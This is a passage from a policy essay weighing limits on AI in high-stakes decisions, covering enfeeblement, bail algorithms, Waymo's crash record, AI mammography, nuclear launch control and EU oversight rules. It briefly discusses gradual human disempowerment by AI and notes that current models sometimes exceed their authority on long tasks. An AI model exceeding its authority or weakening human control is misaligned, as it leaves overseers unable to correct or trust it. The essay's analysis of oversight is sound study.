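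Another objection is that people might benefit from handing over decisions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent and that aligned AI, meaning AI with the right goals, could do much better. *Also very rough response*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, answers that an AI can be aligned in the common sense of doing what its developer wants and still leave most people without power. If so, the effect on later generations depends on whose wishes the AI follows and whether anyone can change that.

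### Enfeeblement

Unlike disempowerment, which concerns what people are allowed or able to influence, enfeeblement concerns what they are capable of doing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, describes how enfeeblement could develop. As the world becomes faster and more complicated, people hand more of its problems to AI, which accelerates and complicates it further. Eventually AI does nearly all the thinking, and people have little reason to learn anything difficult. They might be rich and comfortable, but they couldn't run their civilisation without AI.

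*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) considers an extreme case, in which AI makes better choices than people do. A person who insists on choosing for herself will then usually end up worse off. Each decision to delegate is therefore sensible, but a lifetime of them may leave her unable to choose well on her own.

Kallel and El Louadi raise the main objection to such fears, that people have had them before and been wrong. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Printing, the telephone and the internet caused similar alarm, and people adapted each time. This record should lower confidence in new predictions of this kind. But Kallel and El Louadi also see limits to the comparison, because writing stores the results of thinking, whereas AI can do the reasoning itself.

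Go is a more direct test, because AI plays the game better than any human. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied millions of moves by professional players and found that the quality of their decisions improved after AlphaGo became the first program to beat a top professional. But people play Go because they enjoy it or want to win. They have neither reason to check insurance claims, so that skill could disappear much more easily.

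There is no good evidence that a whole population's reasoning will decline permanently. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical model in which AI can either weaken or strengthen human thinking, and they call irreversible decline an open empirical question. Studies of individual skill mostly cover minutes or months. If one generation forgot how to reason carefully, its children could still learn, provided they had teachers and some reason to make the effort. A lasting decline would therefore have to persist through schools and incentives, which later generations could change if they still had the influence to do so.

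### A duty to preserve human life

Suppose premise 4 is true for some abilities. Under premise 5, people now have a duty not to impose that danger on later generations. The philosopher Hans Jonas defended such a duty in a 1979 book, published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He thought older ethics dealt mainly with people who live at the same time and can answer one another's claims. Modern technology lets people affect those who won't exist for centuries and can do nothing in return. Jonas compared our responsibility for them to a parent's for a newborn, which doesn't depend on getting anything back. He concluded that people must act so that genuine human life can continue on earth.

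Jonas also held that when humanity's survival or nature is at stake, people should give more weight to a prediction of disaster than to one of success. He thought people may gamble with their own property, but not with the existence or essence of humanity as a whole.

This principle supports premise 5 only for the largest dangers. If a country loses the skill of reading mammograms, women may die, but human life will continue. Gradual disempowerment or severe enfeeblement would be closer to what Jonas had in mind, because he considered the capacity for responsibility part of "genuine" life. These routes also have the least evidence. And his rule about predictions can't settle whether to rely on AI if doing without it also carries some risk of disaster, for example because people fail to develop a vaccine in time.

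### The value of keeping options open

A more modest argument applies even without a catastrophe. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) studied the decision whether to develop wild land whose future value is uncertain. Building on the land can't be undone, but people who leave it alone can still build later. Arrow and Fisher showed that being able to decide later has a value, which people miss if they compare only the average costs and benefits of building or not building.

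Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital network can save £10 million a decade by no longer training radiologists. It already has enough radiologists for the first decade, and by the end of that decade it will know whether its AI is dependable. There is a 20 percent chance that the AI isn't dependable. In that case, having no new radiologists would cost £70 million in the second decade, because the network couldn't rebuild its training in time.

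| Plan | Expected training cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training now | £0 | £14 million | £14 million |
| Train for both decades, whatever happens | £20 million | £0 | £20 million |
| Train for a decade, then decide | £12 million | £0 | £12 million |

If the managers compare only the first two plans, they will stop training. The third plan costs the least, because they pay for the second decade of training only if they need it. It costs less than stopping now if the chance that the AI is undependable is above one in six.

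Waiting gains nothing if nobody will know more about the AI in ten years than they do now. The case for keeping an option open also depends on the resources it takes, and no society has enough to keep every old skill alive. But this approach applies to ordinary skills as well as to catastrophes, and the network can use the AI throughout the first decade as long as it also keeps training people.

### People who would not otherwise exist

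In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a puzzle that affects any duty to distant generations. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. If a society comes to rely on AI in its hospitals, courts and offices, then after a century or two perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a different policy.

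Imagine Ana, who is born in 2200 into a society that can't run its hospitals when the AI fails. Her life is harder than the lives people would have had in a more careful society, but she is glad to be alive. If people in 2026 had been more careful about relying on AI, she would never have existed. Their choice doesn't seem to have made her worse off, so it's unclear how they harmed her. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

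Parfit replied that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. When the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. On this view, the careless policy is wrong because it leads to worse lives. Parfit looked for a principle that would also cover policies that change how many people live, but he never found one that satisfied him.

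Other philosophers think an act can harm someone without leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Elizabeth Harman has argued that an act can harm someone by causing her pain or illness, even if it also gave her a life worth living. On this view, Ana could complain about the hospital failure itself. But everyone who has a child causes someone to suffer at some point, so defenders of the view have to explain why having children is usually permissible. David Boonin instead accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that people like Ana aren't wronged by the choices that led to their existence.

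The problem is also smaller for AI than it first appears, because most of the routes described above would begin to do damage within a few decades, when many of the people affected will be people who are alive today. A five-year-old today will be 45 in 2066, and a society that leaves her without working hospitals makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Premise 5 needs Parfit's reply or Harman's only for people not yet born, whose existence may depend on what we choose.

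### The harm of doing without AI

A duty to later generations can also be a reason to use more AI. If AI raised economic growth by half a percentage point a year, people would be about 28 percent richer after 50 years than without it. They would also inherit any medicines and scientific discoveries that came sooner. Bernardi and colleagues warn that restricting what AI can do tends to block useful applications along with harmful ones, and they want societies to put more effort into adapting. The non-identity problem doesn't favour either side, since people born into a poorer world without AI couldn't say that the decision to forgo it had made them worse off.

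For later generations, adopting AI too late is often easier to correct than depending on it too much. If a country adopts a good diagnostic system ten years late, patients die in the meantime, but people born in 2100 will probably still have the system. If the country stops training pathologists for forty years, people born in 2100 may have to rebuild the profession from old textbooks. Delay therefore mostly harms people alive now and soon after, while lost expertise could harm people for much longer. But some delays could also leave later generations much worse off, such as a vaccine arriving too late to prevent a devastating pandemic.

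For premise 4, there is reasonably good evidence that particular skills can be lost and are expensive to rebuild. The evidence that AI will cause such losses across a whole society is weak, and claims of permanent disempowerment or enfeeblement are speculative. This is enough to support a duty to keep training people and recording what they know, because later generations would otherwise suffer the loss. It gives much less support to a duty to keep AI out of hospitals, since pathologists can train with real slides and still use AI for their patients.

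## Whether imperfect systems should be used anyway

Premise 6 is that limiting AI would prevent more harm than it would cause, and the most serious objection to it is that human decisions are also imperfect. If a program misses 50 cancers a year and the doctors it replaced would have missed 80, keeping it out of the hospital leaves 30 more patients a year with an undetected cancer. So a system's error rate alone is not a reason to limit it. We need to know whether using the system does less harm than relying on people, and researchers have been comparing experts with formulas for almost a century.

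### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each prisoner, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, were good signs. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). They also left many cases undecided.

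Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 comparisons of expert judgment with statistical formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. By 1996 his colleague William Grove had found 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula did clearly better in 64, the experts did clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. "Clearly better" meant a gap about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent right. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more.

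Formulas do well partly because they treat the same facts the same way every time. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan note that in American courts, the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day.

Many professionals told Meehl that averages are irrelevant to a unique patient. He and Grove replied that a patient offered an operation wants to know how many people die during it, even though she will only have it once. This is a good reply if the choice is between a few known options. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl's result requires a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and performance to be scored only on average. Parole decisions fit this description fairly well. The crew of Air France 447 had no such set of outcomes to choose from, so we can learn little from Meehl's 136 studies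 about whether a formula would have done better.

### Bail decisions in New York

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used several years of New York City cases to test whether a machine-learning program could make this decision better. They mainly measured how many released defendants failed to return to court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

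If the program recommends releasing a defendant whom the judge jailed, the records can't show whether he would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this gap in the records by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that courts assign cases to them more or less at random.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 don't return to court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 don't return. The program, which has been trained on other cases, selects for jail the ten people it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. If seven of those ten are among the 18 who didn't return, the program's choices leave 80 people released, of whom 11 don't return. That is four fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people jailed. All the outcomes used in this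 comparison are known, because the lenient judge released all 90.

This method can only test a program stricter than the lenient judge. To estimate what would happen if the program made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. In that simulation, the program reduced failures by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more failures. It could do this while reducing racial disparities.

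These figures would be too optimistic if judges jail people for good reasons that aren't in the records, such as a threat made in court. But Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to copy the judges' usual decisions, and it did better than the judges. Whatever the judges saw in the courtroom seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

Judges usually receive a program's recommendation and can overrule it. Meehl accepted that overruling is sometimes right. His example was a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg, which a formula based on his habits would miss. But judges think they have found such exceptions far too often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those judges would have done as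 well by overruling at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, so a ban on overruling would also have prevented some good decisions.

### How many lives would waiting cost?

Even if an AI system is only slightly better than people today, holding it back until it is nearly perfect could be costly. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that puts numbers on this for American roads. Two of their scenarios show the effect:

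| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-launch scenario, self-driving cars learn from the miles they drive and are about 90 percent safer than today's drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves ran 500 versions with different assumptions, and in every one, launching early saved more lives in the long run than launching later. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that launching early also usually saved more lives within 15 years.

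About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Driverless cars that covered 1 percent of the miles and were 10 percent safer than human drivers would save roughly 37 lives a year, while cars that covered 80 percent of the miles and were 90 percent safer would save about 27,000. Nearly all of the benefit would therefore come decades after launch, and the case for launching early depends on whether doing so makes the cars improve sooner.

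The same arithmetic also proves more than most people would accept. If the first cars were 10 percent *more* dangerous than human drivers, they would cost only 37 lives a year at that stage, and the model could still favour selling them. Kalra and Groves don't propose this. Kalra also warned that a backlash after a bad crash could stop the whole industry, and she thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, which RAND disclosed and said had no influence on the work.)

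Driverless cars have followed neither scenario. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, has improved its cars with a fleet of a few thousand in a handful of cities, and consumers still can't buy one. A small fleet that grows as its record improves provides much of the learning while putting far fewer people at risk.

The baseline should also include other ways to save the same lives. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object that advocates present driverless cars as the only solution to road deaths, which draws attention away from alternatives. If lower speed limits could save 5,000 of those lives next year, a city that only waits for driverless cars is also choosing to let people die.

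### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, they had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured someone and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. The company puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo's cars and about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance.

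Waymo calculated those figures itself. There is also a peer-reviewed paper, but it too comes from Waymo and covers only 56.7 million miles. Waymo says it found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at junctions. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, serious injuries were down by 85 percent. Outsiders can check part of this because Waymo reports its crashes to federal authorities. Quartz (2026) also mentions research with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

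We know much less about deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an independent researcher on self-driving vehicle safety, says Waymo will need to drive about a billion miles before anyone can compare its death rate with that of human drivers. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles Americans drive, so we would expect only about three deaths in 270 million miles. One or two more or fewer would greatly change the rate.

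Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, writes that robotaxis make mistakes people wouldn't, such as driving through an active crime scene where police had their guns drawn. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that what matters is how often each kind of driver does something dangerous. That is right about injuries, because a broken leg is just as bad whether or not a person would have made the same mistake. But the reply can't settle whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and Waymo's taxis drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

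The comparison also depends on which human driver we choose. Average crash rates include drunk and exhausted drivers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* considers holding driverless cars to the standard of a professional, such as a bus driver, but doubts that the idea of reasonable care makes sense for a machine. For measuring harm, the best comparison is with whoever would otherwise have driven. If a careful taxi driver has half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's cars, which have 82 percent fewer than average, would still have 64 percent fewer than she does (18 is 36 percent of 50).

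### Mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence in medicine comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden either to screening with AI or to the country's usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read images scored 9 or less, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

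In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and their colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers to find out what the screening had missed. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening but before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | about 53,000 | about 53,000 |
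| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12 percent cut in interval cancers that AusDoc's headline attributes to AI is a difference of only 11 women, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large between two groups of this size. The researchers set out to show that screening with AI wasn't meaningfully worse, and they did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that fewer of the interval cancers were advanced or aggressive, and that the radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do.

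The 29 percent rise in cancers found at screening is harder to interpret. With AI, the radiologists found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer women came back with an interval cancer. Some of the other 65 cancers might have been found at a later screening. Others might have grown too slowly ever to make the woman ill, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Either way, the share found at screening goes up, so it may overstate the benefit of AI.

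Even on a cautious reading, the trial counts heavily against premise 6 for this use. A ban would not clearly prevent any missed cancers, and it would give radiologists almost 80 percent more reading to do. But a hospital that dismisses half its radiologists because of these results can't easily go back to double reading if the software later fails. The trial did not measure that risk, because it compared two ways of screening while both were available.

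### When a person and an AI do worse together

Radiologists in MASAI made every final decision, and the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone. In other fields, researchers have compared people, AI and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended to show gains.

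Which of the two was better alone also made a difference. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, picks out the example of fake hotel reviews, and another experiment used photographs of birds:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who can identify birds well can probably also tell when the AI has misidentified one. The people judging the reviews did little better than chance on their own, so they had no good way of knowing when to overrule the AI. They still did much better with it than without it, so a company that had to choose between the two should give them the AI.

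The experiments are at least three years old, and most used much weaker AI than today's. But in the more recent data that Kong and colleagues analysed, GPT-4o alone would also have done better than the people it helped. As AI improves, more tasks will probably come to resemble the fake-review task, and requiring a person to approve every decision will then add errors in some of them. However, that person may also be the only fallback when the system breaks down.

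### Rare disasters

Someone who accepts all these results can still defend limits on AI on the grounds that average results may not reflect rare disasters. In a hypothetical example, AI software prevents 40 deaths a year across a hospital network, but each year there is a small chance that a shared fault goes unnoticed and kills 5,000 patients. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the fault would kill an average of five patients a year, and the network should keep the software. If it is 1 in 100, the average would be 50, and the network would be better off without the software.

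Ten years without a disaster would hardly help the managers decide, because the chance of that is 99 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second. The reply is therefore correct that a good average, even over many years, can't rule out a disaster.

The network could release new versions in stages, as CrowdStrike now does. If each version is used on only a twentieth of the patients until staff have checked the results, and a fault would show up in that time, the worst case falls from 5,000 deaths to 250. Even if the chance of such a fault is 1 in 100 each year, it would then kill an average of 2.5 patients a year, far fewer than the 40 the software saves.

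This reply justifies limiting how many people a system can affect at once and how fast. It applies where one fault can do great and irreversible damage, as with hospital software or missile defence. It is a weaker argument against Waymo, which can take its cars off the road after a bad crash.

### Who gains and who is harmed

A system can reduce total harm and still make some people worse off. Suppose a bank's program reduces the number of reliable customers wrongly refused a loan from 100 a year to 60, but the number of recent immigrants among them rises from 10 to 20. The immigrants could fairly object that the bank has improved its service for other customers while making it worse for them.

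Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used data from New York's bail judges to show that algorithms discriminate when the information they use differs systematically between people who would behave in the same way. For example, two men may be equally likely to return to court, but one has more arrests on his record because police patrol his street more often. In this case, correcting for such differences removed the discrimination and also made the predictions more accurate.

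The reply justifies measuring errors separately for each group and correcting the program. If the bank can't correct it, staff should handle the affected group's applications, much as the doctor handled the scans from the old scanner herself. A complete ban would return the other customers to the higher error rate without helping the immigrants any more than this would. But somebody outside the bank needs access to the figures, because an institution that profits from its own errors, as Michigan did, has little reason to look for them.

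### Who answers for the decision

One objection is that a human being must make the decision, even if a program is more accurate. If a judge wrongly jails a man, he can demand her reasons and appeal, but a program can't apologise or be punished for its mistakes.

Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee that the right person will answer for a mistake. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a system they have little control over. In the case of the Air France 447 crash, however, the French appeal court held the companies responsible and not the pilots. A court can therefore make somebody answer for a failure of automation without requiring a person to approve each decision.

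For most decisions, people need someone to be legally responsible for any harm, and they need to be able to learn the reasons for a decision and get it changed if it is wrong. Compensation and an investigation would help a woman whose cancer went undetected, but it wouldn't help her to know that a tired radiologist missed it instead of a program.

Criminal punishment is different because a defendant is arguably owed more than an accurate outcome. He should be able to argue his case to someone who can understand it and be persuaded. If a program's makers can't explain why it recommended ten years in prison, that is a reason to limit its role in sentencing, even if its predictions are good. The strength of that reason depends on how much one values such a hearing.

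### When the baseline gets worse

The last reply is the one most closely connected with dependence. People may get worse at a task because they use AI for it, so a comparison with their unaided performance makes the AI look more useful than it is. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Cancers found out of 100 | Before doctors get AI | After ten years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 80 | 72 |
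| Doctor with AI | 86 | 83 |

In the tenth year, researchers would find that AI helps doctors detect 11 more cancers than they would without it, up from six at the start. The manufacturer could advertise this as progress, although doctors with AI now find three fewer cancers than they did at the start, and only three more than doctors who had never used AI. If detection with AI had dropped to 78, patients would be worse off than before anyone bought the software, but the tenth-year study would still show a benefit.

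The Polish colonoscopy results could be a real example, though the change in patients may explain them instead.

Removing the AI also becomes harder as doctors get worse at finding cancers without it. At the start, doctors would have missed six more cancers out of every 100 if the AI had been taken away. Ten years later, they would miss 11 more. A limit that would have done little harm in the first year may do more harm than good in the tenth. The reply therefore supports acting early but not refusing the software, because doctors with AI still find more cancers than they did before they had it.

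To guard against a loss of skill, the hospital should test its doctors without AI before they start using it, to record a baseline, and at regular intervals afterwards. Doctors can do these tests, and any extra practice, on old scans for which the diagnosis is already known, so no patient has to go without the AI. If their skill keeps falling anyway, and the hospital needs them as a fallback, it would have to reserve a share of real cases for doctors to read unaided. At the start, reading 5 percent of scans without AI would mean missing only an extra 0.3 out of every 100 cancers.

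### Four arrangements to compare

Anyone deciding whether to use an AI system should therefore compare the expected harm from a person alone, the AI alone, both together, and both together after years of use. For the three uses discussed here, the evidence is uneven:

| | Mammograms | Bail | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Measured in MASAI, with two radiologists | Measured for released defendants | Measured from crash records |
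| AI alone | Not tested in MASAI | Simulated, and better than judges | Fewer injuries in Waymo's cities, too little data on deaths |
| Both together | At least as good as two radiologists | Most judges who overrule the algorithm do worse than it | Poor when a driver only had to watch, in Volvo's test |
| Both after years of use | Unknown | Unknown | Waymo's passengers never have to take over |

The comparison should also include the best alternative without AI. For a hospital that can't hire enough radiologists, the realistic alternative may be a six-month queue, not two attentive experts reading every scan.

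No vendor can fill in the bottom row before a hospital buys the software, because the result depends on how the hospital's staff change. The hospital can find out only by testing them each year, starting before the software arrives.

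## Ways of limiting AI in critical decisions

Testing doctors every year limits the danger from AI while letting a hospital keep using it. Most laws and company rules take other approaches. Some keep AI out of a decision, some require a person to oversee it, and some allow it only after someone has shown that it is reliable. Another option is to allow it only where people can take over when it fails. These limits affect different factors in the formula for harm, which multiplies the error rate by the chance that nobody notices, the chance that recovery fails, and the severity.

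| Limit | What it changes | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding AI | Replaces the AI's errors with human ones | The benefits of a better system | AI's influence on earlier steps |
| Human oversight | The chance that nobody notices an error | Staff time, and good advice overruled | Overseers who stop checking |
| Evidence of reliability | The error rate | Testing and delay | Rare errors, later changes, fading skills |
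| A working fallback | The chance that recovery fails | Training and practice | Errors that nobody notices |

### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. As he later explained, he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he didn't trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for launches.

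Petrov's job was to interpret a warning for the people who had the authority to launch, so a rule that only humans may order a launch would have made no difference that night. He had a second source of evidence and a reason to distrust the machine, and both helped. An officer who had seen the same system give correct readings for ten years might have passed the warning on.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the two countries' first such statement. American policy already went further. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that Biden wanted a human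 "in the loop" for informing launch decisions as well as executing them. That would cover a job like Petrov's, which involved assessing missile warnings, whereas the joint statement covers only the final decision.

Governments have since repeated the principle without making it binding:

- In December 2025, the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, according to a Russian news site's article, Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*.
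- After Xi met Donald Trump in September 2026, China's account of the meeting affirmed that AI must stay under human control. The two countries also planned talks on AI, but with no means of enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.
- In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.
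- On 19 November, the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have not formally committed to renouncing them. A formal commitment would also be hard to verify, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software that controls them.

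Most countries would lose very little by keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Horowitz and colleagues expect a state to be most tempted to automate if it fears losing its weapons before it can retaliate. Countries would lose more by keeping automation out of early warning, where it can process information quickly and give leaders more time to think. But a president with a few minutes to decide may defer to a warning system as a radiologist defers to her software, and a ban on AI launch decisions would not prevent that.

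### Fully autonomous weapons

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which later demanded the right to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person's approval. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough for such weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon replied that private companies shouldn't dictate how the military operates, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports.

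In March 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August, a California judge struck one down as illegal retaliation for criticising the government. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment, the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

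On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing. Unless Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can keep the company's products out of defence work.

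The rulings were about retaliation and Anthropic's control over its software, so they don't settle whether Claude could be trusted with a weapon. Amodei's claim is plausible, since current models still fail often on long tasks and sometimes exceed their authority. But the published tests of these failures didn't involve choosing targets, and soldiers also kill the wrong people. The Pentagon's reply is about who should decide, so both sides could be right. The technology may not be ready, and it may still be wrong for a supplier to make that decision instead of an elected government. If reliability is the only objection, the exclusion should end once a system makes fewer deadly mistakes than the soldiers it would replace.

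*Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its AI to direct autonomous weapons or make "high-stakes automated decisions". But a contract binds only one supplier, and a military can automate weapons without that supplier, as the Patriot launcher that fired automatically in 2003 showed. Requiring a person's approval may not change much either. The Straits Times notes that AI can greatly increase the number of potential targets and cut the time for each decision from hours to minutes or seconds.

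Excluding a system is also harder once an institution depends on it. In March, the government said it would move away from Anthropic's AI, but the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. The model was "deeply embedded" in military systems, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

### Bans on decisions by AI alone

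In September 2026, California banned employers from firing people solely on an AI system's decision. The European Union has had a broader rule since 2018. Article 22 of its data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The rule has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

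This right could have helped many of the people whom Michigan's software falsely accused of fraud, if the agency had also told them the reason. But the word "solely" leaves a gap, because a manager could dismiss everyone the software selects and claim to have made each decision himself. European data-protection authorities say that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

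A court can easily find out who signed a dismissal, but it can't easily tell whether that person thought about the decision. A ban on decisions by AI alone therefore amounts to a requirement for human oversight, and it protects people only if the human can and does disagree with the AI.

### What the EU expects of overseers

The EU's AI Act covers oversight in more detail. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending, policing and medical devices, but not to military ones. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The article also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on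 it. However, lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities, so the rule might not prevent arrests like those in Detroit.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements for companies from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

People can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. The drivers in Volvo's test knew that they were responsible for supervising the car, and 21 of them still crashed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) identifies another gap in the Act, which requires overseers to be competent but doesn't specify how they are to stay competent once AI does the routine work.

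### How oversight can backfire

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight required of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency might never get approval for a program that often accuses innocent people, but it can win approval by promising that an official will review every case. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. Elected representatives or the public would then review the proposal.

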